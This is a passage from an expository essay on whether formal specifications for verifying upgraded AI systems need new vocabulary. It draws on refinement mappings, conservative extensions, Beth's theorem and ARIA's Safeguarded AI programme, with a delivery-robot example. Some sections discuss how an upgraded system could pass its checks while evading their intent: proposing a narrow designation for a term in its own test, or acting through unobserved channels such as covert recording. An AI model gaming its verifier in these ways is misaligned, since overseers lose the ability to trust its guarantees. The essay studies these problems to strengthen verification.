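A trained neural network is a little like that rigged language. The network might represent "about to step out" by a single internal signal, so the concept has a very short description in the network's own language. Defining it in the old language means writing out the part of the network that computes the signal. Each upgrade may bring a different internal language with a different constant. The theorem doesn't limit how these constants grow from one upgrade to the next, so it would allow constants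 of a million, a billion and a trillion bits for three successive upgrades.

It is also hard to know when a long description is longer than it has to be. Friedman (2005), in *Complexity of notions/intermediate degrees*, considers measuring a mathematical object by the number of symbols it takes to define it from a language's basic terms, counting all the intermediate definitions. Anyone who writes a definition has shown that the object needs at most that many symbols. Showing that it needs at least some number appears to be extremely difficult, Friedman notes, even for very simple objects. If the best known definition of a concept is too long to use, people usually can't tell whether the language is at fault or whether they have missed a shorter definition. (Logicians do have some results about how long definitions must be.)

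The theorem also covers only strings, whereas a designation links a term to something that isn't a string. This limit matters more for systems that act in the world. A short program could have described exactly when the panel light at Three Mile Island came on without revealing that the valve was open. A universal language also cannot recover information that its inputs lack, so it cannot distinguish the two people at the kerb if the verifier receives only positions and speeds.

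### Specifying behaviour and ignoring internals

Engineers often specify a system without describing its internal concepts. They choose some observables, the features that count as visible from outside, and specify which sequences of them are acceptable. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out when this method can succeed in "The Existence of Refinement Mappings" (1991).

In their framework a specification is itself a simple machine, with visible and hidden parts. A more detailed system implements it if every visible sequence the system can produce is one that the simple machine could also produce. To prove this, an engineer looks for a refinement mapping, a rule that assigns a state of the simple machine to each state of the detailed system. The mapping must leave the visible part unchanged and send starting states to starting states. It must also send every step of the detailed system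 either to a step the simple machine allows or to no change at all. (A further condition covers promises that something eventually happens, such as a delivery.)

Suppose the delivery robot's only observable is whether it is moving or stopped, and the specification lets it alternate between the two. An upgraded robot has three internal states: cruising, yielding to someone about to step out, and parked. The robot slows down but keeps rolling while it yields, so the mapping sends both cruising and yielding to "moving", and parked to "stopped". When the robot goes from cruising to yielding, the mapped state stays at "moving". When it goes from yielding to parked, the mapped state changes to "stopped". The specification allows both, and it needs no term for "about to step out" because the mapping already sends yielding to "moving".

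Sometimes a system meets its specification, but no mapping exists from the system's states to the specification's. For example, a specification might come from an old robot that alternated between two brakes, A and B, and have a hidden part that tracks which brake is next. The new robot has one brake and two states, moving and stopped. From outside, the two robots behave identically. But a mapping has to assign a next brake to the new robot's "moving" state, and neither choice works, because the next brake should be A on one trip and B on the following trip.

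Abadi and Lamport address this by adding auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof and do not affect what the system does. A history variable records something about the past. Here it records whether the robot has stopped an odd or even number of times, which is enough to work out the next brake. A prophecy variable records a guess about the future. It helps if the old robot chose which of two houses to stop at before setting off, and the new one chooses on the way. Until the new robot chooses, the prophecy variable holds the choice it will eventually make, so the mapping can match the new robot to an old one that has already chosen.

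Abadi and Lamport proved that, under some technical conditions, if a system implements its specification, then adding these two kinds of variable to the system is always enough to make a refinement mapping possible. Under those conditions, unfamiliar internal concepts can't make such a proof impossible. The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, and finding one for a large neural network could be extremely hard. The mapping also has to describe the new system's states, so the new concepts still need definitions. But the upgrade's makers can supply those definitions with the proof, so nobody has to write them into the specification beforehand.

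### Effects outside the observables

The method fails when an upgrade changes something that matters but not the observables. Suppose an upgrade gives the robot better cameras and a larger memory, and the robot starts recording who is at home and when. It still moves and stops exactly as before. If moving and stopped are the only observables, any specification that accepts the old robot must also accept the upgraded one. The old robot couldn't have kept such a record, so its makers had little reason to think of one.

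The makers could include among their observables every channel through which the robot can affect anything, such as its motors, radio and loudspeaker, without trying to anticipate what it will use them for. A rule that the radio may send only the robot's location and delivery status uses old terms, and it would keep the record from leaving by radio. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because a machine's channels change less often than its concepts do. But it depends on the list being complete, and designers can miss a channel. For example, attackers have extracted secrets from programs by measuring their running time, which the designers had not treated as an output.

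A complete list of the robot's possible outputs would still not specify which ones are acceptable. If the upgraded robot can talk to customers, every word it speaks is observable. But whether it misled someone into signing for a damaged parcel depends on what that person believed and what the robot knew, and no short formula over the words captures that. The makers could restrict the robot to a list of approved sentences. A verifier could then check it against a specification in the old terms, but the robot could no longer answer most questions.

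## The view that the specification can grow with the system

Restricting the robot to approved sentences would keep the old language adequate, but only by giving up much of the upgrade. On the third view, people should change the language instead. When an upgrade introduces an important concept that the specification can't express, they add a term for it and judge the upgrade in the richer language. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out how to do much of this safely. The hardest part is saying what the new term refers to, especially if the upgraded system understands the concept better than its makers do.

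### Adding a term

Somebody first has to propose the term. The delivery robot's makers might propose it after noticing that they want different verdicts on the two people at the kerb, whom no formula in the old language can distinguish. Once they agree on the verdicts, they can prove that the old language can't express them. But they did not learn from logic that they should compare those two scenes, or that the verdicts should differ.

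The makers then define or designate the term. A definition requires little trust, because a program like Lean's kernel can check it. "About to step out" has no definition in the old terms, so they have to designate it, perhaps as "trying to enter the road, and going to do so within two seconds unless something intervenes". No proof can show that these words pick out the right people. The makers can ask ten people to label the same hundred video clips, and rewrite the designation if the labels often differ.

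Adding the word to the grammar is easy by comparison. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) describes specifications in a restricted form of English, where each word has an entry giving its grammatical type and formal meaning. Adding a word requires a new entry but no change to the few general rules of grammar. Someone who defines a new algebraic structure in a proof library can include the entries for its vocabulary.

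The makers also have to check that the old guarantees survive. In classical logic, new axioms never invalidate an old proof, because everything the proof relied on is still there. The danger is that they make false statements about the old terms provable. Suppose the makers add two axioms:

- every stationary obstacle within two metres of the road is about to step out
- anything about to step out is within one metre of the road.

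Together these imply that no stationary obstacle stands between one and two metres from the road. That statement uses only old terms, and a single lamp post can make it false. A verifier that relied on it might approve a planner that cuts across that strip at full speed.

The makers can rule this out by proving that the extension is conservative. One way is to show that, whatever the old facts are, the new term can be applied so that the axioms are true. This is easy if they keep only the second axiom, since it holds when the term applies to nothing. If they keep both, no way of applying the term works when there is a lamp post 1.5 metres from the road. No general procedure can determine whether an extension is conservative for all possible axioms, so the makers may have to choose axioms for which they can find a proof. Even a conservative axiom can be false. For example, someone running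 towards the road from three metres away may well be about to step out.

With the term in place, the makers can restate old requirements. "Pass every obstacle beside the road at walking pace" might become "pass anyone about to step out at walking pace", so the robot no longer has to slow down for lamp posts. They can prove that the old rule is stricter, given that everyone about to step out counts as an obstacle beside the road. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. People would still have to choose the verdict they prefer in each case.

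Finally, the verifier uses the term to judge upgrades. It may be able to prove that a planner slows down whenever the robot's vision module labels somebody "about to step out", but it can't prove from the formulas alone that the module labels the right people. The guarantee therefore depends on an error rate that the makers have to estimate by comparing the labels with human judgements.

### Moving requirements between languages

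In "Institutions: Abstract Model Theory for Specification and Programming" (1992), Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed a general account of how to move specifications between languages. Computer scientists were writing specifications in more and more logics, and Goguen and Burstall wanted results that would hold for all of them.

An institution consists of a collection of vocabularies, the sentences that can be written in each, the models of each, and a rule for which sentences are true in which models. A model is a situation as one vocabulary describes it. A map σ from an old vocabulary to a new one assigns a new term to each old term. Old sentences can then be translated into the new vocabulary by replacing each old term with its counterpart. Models are translated in the opposite direction, from new to old, by ignoring whatever the old terms can't describe.

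The satisfaction condition requires these two movements to agree. For every sentence φ in the old vocabulary and every model *M*′ of the new one,

*M*′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if *M*′|σ ⊨ φ.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", σ(φ) is the translated sentence, and *M*′|σ is the model cut down to the old terms. In words, the translation of an old sentence is true in a new situation exactly when the old sentence is true of that situation as the old vocabulary describes it.

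Suppose the robot's new vocabulary renames "obstacle" as "object" and adds the label "about to step out". The old sentence "an obstacle is half a metre from the road" becomes "an object is half a metre from the road". Adding or removing that label doesn't change whether the sentence is true.

The satisfaction condition also means that the makers don't have to redo their old proofs. If φ follows from the old theory, then σ(φ) follows from the translated theory, whatever terms the makers have added. When a new situation makes the translated theory true, the condition implies that the cut-down situation makes the old theory true, and therefore φ as well. Applying the condition again, the new situation makes σ(φ) true.

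How useful this guarantee is depends on how well the map matches old terms to new ones. Suppose the map sends "obstacle" to the new term "hard obstacle", so that the requirement never to touch an obstacle becomes a requirement never to touch a hard one. The satisfaction condition still holds, because only hard things are now obstacles in the cut-down model. But a robot that bumps into people could meet the translated requirement. The makers have to compare the designations of the two terms to notice this, and sometimes no new term will match the old one exactly.

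### Rules for terms that nobody has added yet

Some rules apply to new terms without any translation. From "P and Q" you can infer P, whatever sentences P and Q turn out to be. A pattern like this, which people accept for any vocabulary they might later add, is an open-ended schema. Mathematical induction is a more powerful example:

P(0) ∧ ∀*x*[P(*x*) → P(*x* + 1)] → ∀*x* P(*x*).

By the induction schema, if 0 has a property P, and whenever a number has P the next number does too, then every number has P. In a fixed language, the schema stands for an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula of the language. Feferman, in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, instead lets P stand for any meaningful property that people come to recognise. Strahm (2016), in *Unfolding schematic systems*, gives the rule that allows this. Anyone who has proved a statement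 containing P may replace P with a formula, including one that uses vocabulary added later.

The robot's makers could apply induction to a series of upgrades. If version 0 never exceeds 2 m/s, and every version that meets this limit accepts only successors that meet it, then all versions meet it. Once the makers have designated "about to step out", they can reason in the same way about slowing down for people who are about to step out, starting from the first version that slows down for them.

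They could also write a requirement as a schema, such as "for any harm we designate, the robot must cause it on fewer than one delivery in a million". If they later designate "frightening a passer-by" as a harm, the requirement covers it without an amendment, but nothing in the schema prompts them to designate it.

Feferman thinks a language fixed in advance doesn't fit how mathematicians work. Set theory can express nearly all the concepts they currently use, but Feferman gives exceptions, including the general notion of a category, an abstract system of objects and the maps between them. Mathematicians have also kept introducing new concepts since ancient Greek times. Feferman proposes that finitely many open-ended schemas could constrain all mathematical thinking, present and future, while its vocabulary keeps growing. This combination of fixed rules and a growing vocabulary takes part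 of the second view and part of the third.

Logicians can measure how far some systems grow in this way. Strahm surveys work on "unfolding", the study of what else you ought to accept if you have accepted a given set of schemas. One example starts with zero, the operations of adding and subtracting 1, and induction. Unfolding its operations yields a system as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Fully unfolding its predicates as well yields a system as strong as predicative analysis, a much stronger theory that can also reason about many sets of numbers. This growth has a known limit and comes entirely from reflecting on the concepts of arithmetic. It would never produce the concept "about to step out", which depends on facts about pedestrians.

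Open-ended rules can also lead to false conclusions when a new concept is vague. Feferman's example is "feasibly computable number". The number 1 is feasible, and adding 1 to a feasible number seems to give another feasible number, so by induction every number is feasible, however large. The same could happen with upgrades. Suppose the makers introduce the term "about as cautious as the original robot", and each upgrade changes the robot's caution too little for anyone to notice. Induction then implies that the thousandth version is about as cautious as the original, even if it drives twice as fast. The makers should therefore keep vague terms out of inductive arguments, or replace them with measurable ones.

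### Whether shared rules give shared meanings

The philosophers Charles Parsons and Vann McGee applied open-ended schemas to a different problem, which is how people with separate vocabularies can establish that they are talking about the same thing. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) discusses Parsons's version, in which Kurt and Michael each have their own terms for zero, number and successor (the next number). Each accepts induction for properties stated in the other's terms as well as in his own. Kurt wants to prove that his numbers and Michael's have the same structure.

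Sharing vocabularies in this way doesn't guarantee that Kurt's numbers match Michael's. The paper constructs a model in which everything both speakers accept is true, but Michael's numbers include extra ones that nobody could reach by counting up from zero. Kurt also needs something that connects the two vocabularies. Parsons uses a function *f* that matches Kurt's zero with Michael's zero, and the successor of *x* with the successor of *f*(*x*). Induction on Kurt's numbers then shows that *f* never matches two of them with the same number, and induction on Michael's shows that *f* reaches all of his.

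McGee's argument concerns set theory and assumes that quantifiers such as "for every" range over absolutely everything. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) objects that one speaker may have no right to assume that another's "everything" is unrestricted. *Categorical Quantification* argues that open-ended rules don't give "for every" its intended meaning without substantial further assumptions.

A similar problem could affect specifications. An upgraded robot might interpret "never touch any obstacle" as covering only the obstacles in its own map. It could then follow the same rules of logic as its makers and still hit a bollard missing from the map. To prevent this, the makers would need a designation that ties "any obstacle" to the street itself.

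### CBCL

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language for AI agents that puts several steps of the extension procedure into practice. Agents can define new kinds of message and teach them to one another while they are running. CBCL stands for Common Business Communication Language, a name taken from a 1982 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

CBCL has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask" and "reply". Agents can add others in named collections called dialects. Each new type has a template, which rewrites it as core messages. For example, a logistics dialect can define "track-shipment". When an agent sends this with a package number and a route, the template turns it into a "tell" message to the tracking service, containing a shipment request with normal priority. A dialect's definition is itself a CBCL message, so agents can send it to each other without a central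 registry.

Before installing a dialect, the receiving agent checks it against three rules:

- no template may use itself, either directly or through other templates
- the dialect must declare limits on nesting, output size and checking time, up to 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second
- no dialect may redefine a core message type.

These rules block some obvious attacks. An agent will reject a template called "bomb" that expands into two copies of itself, or a dialect that redefines "tell" as a command to delete a database table. O'Connor also wanted every message to have exactly one reading, so that an attacker couldn't exploit differences in how programs read it. CBCL therefore stays within the deterministic context-free languages, a class that a simple machine can read without ambiguity. Lean has checked 176 theorems about the design, including one showing that the language remains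 in this class however many valid dialects an agent installs.

The slowest rule takes about two millionths of a second to check, and five example dialects with 37 new message types passed the checks. CBCL is good evidence that agents can extend a language at runtime without breaking its existing guarantees about form.

CBCL is much weaker evidence about new concepts, because its extensions only abbreviate core messages and so add no expressive power. The templates can't add up the items on an invoice, for example. Some important terms, such as "shipment-request", appear inside the core messages, and CBCL doesn't determine what they refer to.

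O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL cannot formally constrain meaning. As a partial remedy, authors can include worked examples that pair a dialect message with its intended expansion. A receiving agent runs the examples and checks that it gets the same results. This catches faulty templates, but two agents could pass every example and still disagree about whether "urgent" means within an hour or by tomorrow. O'Connor treats installing a dialect as a public commitment to its stated meaning, so that other agents can hold the installer to it, though they could do this only if they noticed the disagreement.

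### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

Researchers have more ambitious plans for specifications that cover the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). Only level 7 would leave nothing to add, and nobody knows how to reach it. At level 4, a logical formula uses neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states, so developers could add a concept by training another network. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and humans audit them all, so developers could add a concept by having an AI system write another part.

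The framework's self-driving car example includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road, and switch to a backup action if they don't. These monitors could help with the first step of the extension procedure. Repeated alarms near kerbs might show the developers that their model was missing something, although they would still have to work out what.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is trying to build tools for this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in 2024 to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI and broadened the programme's toolkit instead. David Dalrymple, then the programme's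 director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the change came because frontier models had improved faster than expected. He wanted AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit themselves.

The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes moving £18 million from machine learning to tools, and giving up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers in favour of making society more resilient. It also explains what an extendable language might look like. Engineers already use many modelling languages, including differential equations for continuous motion and Markov processes for random change. Choosing any one of them would limit what the toolkit could model, so ARIA is looking for a common mathematical foundation in which people and AI systems can define, combine and refine such languages. Specifications would include limits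 on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the system doing nothing.

If this succeeds, adding a modelling language would be routine. But each new language would have to be definable in the common foundation, so ARIA's plan is partly a version of the view that one fixed language is enough. A foundation that can describe any continuous function can describe the network that detects people about to step out, but people would still have to decide whether "about to step out" is the right name for what the network detects.

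The 2024 framework was meant to provide guarantees about AI systems themselves, whereas the 2026 thesis focuses more on what they produce, such as code, chip designs and control systems. This makes specification easier in many cases, because engineers can write a rule about which data a firewall lets through without referring to the concepts of the AI that wrote the firewall. The programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, where engineers can define many of the relevant terms precisely. Success there would be impressive, but it would provide little evidence about whether the toolkit could handle concepts like "about to step out".

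### Who writes the extension

An upgraded system may be the only one that understands its new concepts well enough to propose terms for them. It would then be writing part of the test it has to pass. Suppose the robot's new planner proposes the term "about to step out" and designates it as "has one foot over the kerb". The extension could be conservative, and all the old theorems would survive, but the robot could pass the test while speeding past people who are leaning into the road. This could happen without any dishonesty, since the system might have learned the concept from recordings in which people always put a foot out first.

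One reply is to accept only terms that the system defines in the existing vocabulary. A checker can fully expand such a definition, so nobody has to trust its author, though people still have to read the definition. This works for stopping distance and for CBCL's dialects, but it excludes the terms that made an extension necessary.

Worked examples can cover terms that have no definition, provided that the system doesn't choose the examples. Suppose a robot's makers label 300 randomly chosen street scenes, and the robot's use of "about to step out" matches every label. If the robot disagreed with its makers on 1 per cent of scenes or more, it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of matching all 300 labels (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This is useful evidence, but only about scenes like those sampled. A planner looking for the fastest route may choose routes that lead to unusual scenes where the robot's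 label is wrong. And if the makers can't apply the concept themselves, they can't label the scenes.

Developers can also separate the system that proposes a change from whatever approves it. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent that builds its own successors, with a language model writing new parts and a separate compiler admitting or rejecting them. The rules for building a successor stay fixed during each construction, and revisions take effect only in the successor. If developers treated specification terms similarly, no version could change a term's meaning while the verifier was using that term to judge the version. But a compiler checks whether code is acceptable as code, so its approval doesn't show whether a designation is a good one.

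The meaning could also drift from one version to the next. Suppose each upgrade shortens the two-second limit in "about to step out" by 10 per cent, a change that seems too small to matter. After ten upgrades the limit is about 0.7 seconds, which may not leave the robot enough time to stop. The makers can guard against this by comparing each proposal with the original designation as well as the latest one.

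A second AI system could look for problems in the extension, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests. It might find the people leaning into the road, but is less likely to if it learned from the same recordings. Ammann lists how much AI systems can help developers as an open question, because the answer depends on how aligned and reliable those systems are.

The most cautious reply is to let AI systems propose any term but have humans designate all the basic ones. The thesis supports part of this approach, since it predicts that trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is funding tools that help people examine the specifications and assumptions. However, the language can then grow only as fast as people come to understand the new terms. If a planner relies on a pattern in how crowds move that nobody can describe, its makers can either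 judge the planner by its effects, described in terms they understand, or reject it.

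## When a new concept can be defined in the old vocabulary

An upgrade that introduces a concept requires a new basic term only if the old vocabulary cannot define that concept. People who think a fixed language falls behind expect upgrades to keep introducing concepts it cannot define, while people who think one language is enough expect that somebody will find a definition. Logicians have an exact test for definability in first-order languages, where "for every" and "some" range over individual things, such as numbers or people, but not over properties or collections of things.

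### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

In 1900 the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa proposed a way to show that a new term can't be defined in a theory's old terms. You look for two models of the theory, meaning situations in which all its statements are true. The models must contain the same things, and each old term must apply to the same things in both, but the new term must apply to different things. Any formula in the old terms would also apply to the same things in both models, so it can't define the new term.

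ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, illustrate the method with "taller than" and "tallest". Their theory places everyone in a single order of height. "Tallest" is easy to define from "taller than", because the tallest person is the one nobody is taller than. The reverse doesn't work. Suppose Ann is the tallest of three people. Ben may be taller than Cem, or Cem taller than Ben, and the theory allows both. The two situations agree on who is tallest and disagree on who is taller than whom, so no formula about being tallest defines "taller than".

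Padoa also claimed that such a pair exists whenever a term has no definition. As Hodges explains in *Tarski on Padoa's method* (2007), Padoa's argument for this was the first proof with a few words changed, and the claim is false for some logics. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that it is true for first-order logic. Let *T* be a first-order theory that uses the old vocabulary and a new term *P*. According to Beth's theorem, these two conditions are equivalent:

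- any two models of *T* that contain the same things and agree on every old term also agree on *P*
- some formula φ in the old vocabulary is such that *T* implies ∀*x*[*P*(*x*) ↔ φ(*x*)].

Under the first condition, the theory and the old terms determine which things *P* applies to (its extension). Under the second, *P* has an explicit definition.

A definition clearly fixes the extension. The converse relies on a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. He showed that if one first-order formula implies another, there is a formula that follows from the first, implies the second and uses only the terms they share. To apply this, we copy the theory, renaming *P* to *P*′ and leaving the old terms unchanged. If the old terms fix the extension of *P*, then the theory together with *P*(*c*) implies "if the copy is true, then *P*′(*c*)". *P* appears only on the first side of this implication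 and *P*′ only on the second, so the formula between them contains only old terms. This formula follows from *P*(*c*) given the theory, and it implies *P*′(*c*) given the copy. Since the copy differs from the theory only in the name of *P*, the formula also implies *P*(*c*) given the theory, and so it defines *P*.

*Synthesizing Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs* (2024) describes how software can construct the definition of a new term from a proof that the old terms determine its meaning. It also describes how database researchers use this method to rewrite queries in terms of the available data.

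### The order of the real numbers

Whether "less than" can be defined on the real numbers depends on which other terms the language has. Addition alone is not enough, because swapping every number with its negative keeps true sums true but reverses the order. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes (−2) + (−3) = −5, which is also true, but 2 is less than 3 and −2 is greater than −3.

Padoa's method requires two models, and both can be built from the real numbers. The first has ordinary addition and the usual order. The second has the same numbers and the same addition, but "less than" is reversed, so that 3 is less than 2. Swapping each number with its negative turns one model into the other, so the same statements about addition and order are true in both. Because the models agree on addition but disagree on "less than", no formula that uses only addition can define "less than".

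The pair no longer works if the language also has multiplication, because 2 × 3 = 6 would become (−2) × (−3) = −6, which is false. *Three classical theorems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an explicit definition:

*x* < *y* ↔ ∃*z*(*z* ≠ 0 ∧ *x* + *z*² = *y*).

*x* is less than *y* when *y* is *x* plus a nonzero square. For example, 3 is less than 5 because 5 is 3 plus the square of √2, but 5 is not less than 3 because no real number has a square of −2.

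The slides use this as an example of Beth's theorem. They start from the usual laws of order, such as the law that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. Under these laws, every nonzero square is positive. Every positive real number is also a square, so the positive numbers must be exactly the nonzero squares. The laws therefore allow only one order, which is the one the definition describes.

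Intuition can be a poor guide to which terms are enough to define another. Adolf Lindenbaum showed in 1926 that equality of distance is not enough to define when one point on a line lies between two others, though you might expect it to be. In the proof, as Hodges presents it, some numbers on the real line stay where they are and others shift by an irrational amount. Equal distances stay equal, but some numbers that were between two others no longer are.

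### The two people at the kerb

The scenes with the phone reader and the person watching for a gap in the traffic are also a Padoa pair. Every old term applies the same way in both scenes, and both fit the makers' theory of the brakes. They differ only in who is about to step out.

If the makers add a term for gaze direction, these scenes no longer agree on every old term. Someone who still thinks that "about to step out" has no definition needs another pair that does. For example, two people might both be watching the traffic, one to find a gap and the other to spot a friend's car. Each term the makers add eliminates some pairs. If no pairs are left, then by Beth's theorem a definition exists, even if nobody has found it.

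The two sides can use this test to settle their disagreement about a particular concept. But nobody can apply it until they have the concept, or can at least tell which things it applies to. Before the upgrade, the makers could have compared the kerb scenes only if they already cared about who was about to step out. So they can't use the test to predict how many of a future system's concepts their language will be unable to define.

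Someone might object that what a person is about to do depends on their body and brain, so a complete physical vocabulary would leave no pairs. Philosophers say that one kind of fact supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, compares supervenience with the first condition in Beth's theorem. If we could state the facts about intentions and bodies in a suitable first-order theory, then intentions would have a physical definition. That is a big assumption, and van Benthem adds that the definition might be too unwieldy for agents with limited abilities.

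### Where Beth's theorem fails

Every street and every robot is finite, but Beth's theorem relies on infinite models. Andréka and Németi (2014) show in *Definability Theory Course Notes* that the theorem fails if we allow only finite models. Their example is about even numbers, but it also works for houses.

Imagine a language whose only old term is "the next house along", for streets that have a first house and a last one. We can describe "alternate house" with two axioms:

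- the first house is an alternate house
- of any two neighbouring houses, exactly one is an alternate house.

On any finite street, only one set of houses fits. For a street of 100 houses, we can also write an explicit definition by listing the first house, the house two along from it and so on. But no single formula works for finite streets of every length. A short formula can only describe what lies within a limited distance, so near the middle of a very long street it is either true of two neighbouring houses or false of both, even though only one of them is an alternate house.

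When only finite models count, a Padoa pair still proves that a term has no definition, but the lack of a pair no longer proves that it has one. This is a limited setback for fixed languages, because a language with more vocabulary may be able to define the term. If the language had addition and house numbers starting from zero, an alternate house would be one whose number is *y* + *y* for some *y*. The makers could also add "alternate house" as a new term with its two axioms. They wouldn't need to designate it, because the axioms and the old terms already determine which houses it applies to.

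Definitions can also be missing in some weaker languages, which logicians use because a procedure can decide whether each statement in them is valid. Beth's theorem fails in the two-variable fragment of first-order logic, where a formula can use only two variables. It holds in the guarded fragment, where "for every" and "some" may range only over things that stand in a stated relation, but a stronger form of it fails there. The stronger form covers definitions that may use only some of the theory's old terms. In full first-order logic, if those terms fix the new one, they also define it, but in the guarded fragment they may fix it without defining it. Jung and Wolter (2020) prove in *Living without Beth and Craig* that a procedure can determine whether such a definition exists in either fragment, but that this is harder than checking whether a statement is valid.

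A language designer may be able to avoid the problem by extending the fragment. According to ten Cate and Comer, the guarded fragment has a decidable extension that restores Craig's theorem, and with it the stronger form of Beth's. The two-variable fragment has no such extension, because the smallest one that restores Craig's theorem is full first-order logic, which is undecidable.

More expressive languages can make definitions too easy. In second-order logic, "some" can range over properties as well as objects. Andréka and Németi give a method for defining any term whose extension is fixed by a finite description: *x* is *P* if some property fits the description of *P* and *x* has that property. Lean can express such definitions, which supports the view that one fixed language is enough. But the definition does little more than repeat the description and may be no easier to check. The method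 also doesn't help with "about to step out", because the makers haven't written a description in terms of positions and speeds that fixes who is about to step out.

### Truth in the language itself

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language that can express enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, even though that concept is precise. The robot's language includes ordinary arithmetic, so the theorem applies to it.

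The proof needs a way for a language about numbers to refer to formulas. Andréka and Németi give each symbol a number and combine the numbers into a single code for each formula. In their system, the formula stating that the first variable equals itself has code 1. Addition and multiplication are enough to express facts about formulas, such as one being the negation of another, as facts about their codes.

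Suppose the language had a formula *T*(*x*, *y*) meaning "the formula with code *x* is true of the number *y*". We could then write a formula *F*(*x*) meaning "the formula with code *x* is not true of *x*". Let *t* be the code of *F*. By the definition of *F*, *F*(*t*) is true exactly when the formula with code *t* is not true of *t*. But that formula is *F*, so *F*(*t*) is true exactly when *F*(*t*) is not true. This is a contradiction, so the language has no such formula *T*.

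A short list of rules nevertheless determines which formulas are true of the ordinary whole numbers. For example, "not A" is true exactly when A is not, and "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of them is. The fact that "true" has no definition is consistent with Beth's theorem, because the theorem guarantees a definition only when the rules fix the extension of "true" in every model of the theory. Any first-order theory of arithmetic also has models with extra numbers that nobody could reach by counting up from zero. Some of these numbers behave like codes of infinitely long formulas, and in some models the rules leave open which of those formulas count as true.

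Tarski's theorem rules out one version of the view that a fixed language is enough, namely that a single language can define every precise concept. The makers could add the term "true" and its rules, but the enlarged language could not define truth for its own statements, however many times they repeated this.

A specification might need the missing concept, for example to require that every statement the upgraded robot proves is true. But the makers do not need a general term for truth if they only care about particular kinds of statement. They could write "Whenever the robot proves that a route avoids every obstacle, the route does avoid every obstacle", which uses only terms for proofs, routes and obstacles. The theorem is also poor evidence that the gap grows with capability, because it applies equally to the language before the first upgrade and after the fiftieth.

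### How long a definition can be

Even when Beth's theorem guarantees that a definition exists, the definition may not be short. Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable rule can take a theory and return a limit on how long the definition will have to be. For example, some theories need a definition longer than the square of the theory's length, and some need one longer than 2 raised to the power of that length.

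Grünstäudl (2024), in *The Beth-Definability Theorem and the Complexity of Explicit Definitions*, gives a proof that combines Tarski's argument with Turing's result about the halting problem (whether a program ever finishes running). It has three main steps:

1. For any computer program, write a theory with a constant *c*, which stands for the number of steps the program takes to halt. Add a term "satisfied", which works like "true" but covers only formulas that begin with at most *c* quantifiers ("for every" or "some").
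2. If the program halts, the theory fixes the extension of "satisfied". But an argument like Tarski's shows that a definition needs roughly *c* alternations between "for every" and "some", give or take a constant. With fewer, the definition would itself be among the formulas that "satisfied" covers, and would lead to a contradiction.
3. A short program can run for an extremely long time before it halts. If we could compute a limit on its running time, we could solve the halting problem by running the program for that long and seeing whether it had stopped. Turing's result rules this out, so we can't compute such a limit, or one on the complexity of the definition.

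A simpler example shows that a definition can need more variables than the description it replaces. Andréka and Németi construct a theory about seven objects and a description that singles out one of them. Both use only three variables, but any formula that defines the object needs at least four. They also report that, for any number *n*, some three-variable description singles out something that no formula with *n* variables can define.

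Some weaker languages do have computable limits, but these can be too large to help. For certain logics, *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) gives a fourfold exponential upper bound on the size of interpolants, the intermediate formulas used to build definitions in proofs of Beth's theorem. A bound of the form 2^(2^(2^(2^*n*))) already has almost 20,000 digits when *n* is 2.

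These results describe the worst case, and Friedman built his theories only to produce long definitions. "Less than" and "stopping distance" can each be defined in one line. Nobody has shown that the concepts AI systems form are more like Friedman's examples than like these. But people who rely on a fixed language can't assume that every definable concept will have a usable definition. Once the makers have proved that the old terms fix a new one, a computer that searches through all formulas and proofs will eventually find a definition, but they have no general way to know beforehand whether it will do so within the robot's lifetime.

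### Missing terms and missing axioms

A Padoa pair shows that the theory and the old vocabulary together don't fix a concept. Sometimes this is because the theory is too weak. Suppose the robot's makers had terms for speed and distance but no theory of the brakes. Two robots could then both be travelling at 10 metres per second, with one stopping in 10 metres and the other in 20, so "stopping distance" could not be defined in terms of speed. Once the makers accept that the brakes always slow the robot at 5 metres per second squared, the second robot is impossible, and stopping distance can be defined in terms of speed.

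The definition of "less than" also depends on the theory. It works for the real numbers because every positive real number has a square root. But suppose the only numbers are those of the form *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are rational. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout keeps every true sum and product true, because both square to 2. It changes the order, however, because √2 is positive and −√2 is negative. These numbers therefore have two different orders that both obey the usual laws. So "less than" can't be defined from addition and multiplication in a theory that consists only of those laws, although it can be in the full theory of the real numbers.

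To find out whether they need a new term or only a new axiom, the makers can ask whether both models in the pair could really occur. Both kerb scenes could, so any true theory has to allow both, and no true axiom will make "about to step out" definable from positions and speeds. If one of the models could not occur, a true axiom might exclude it. In the brakes example, the makers needed to measure the braking rate but didn't need new vocabulary.

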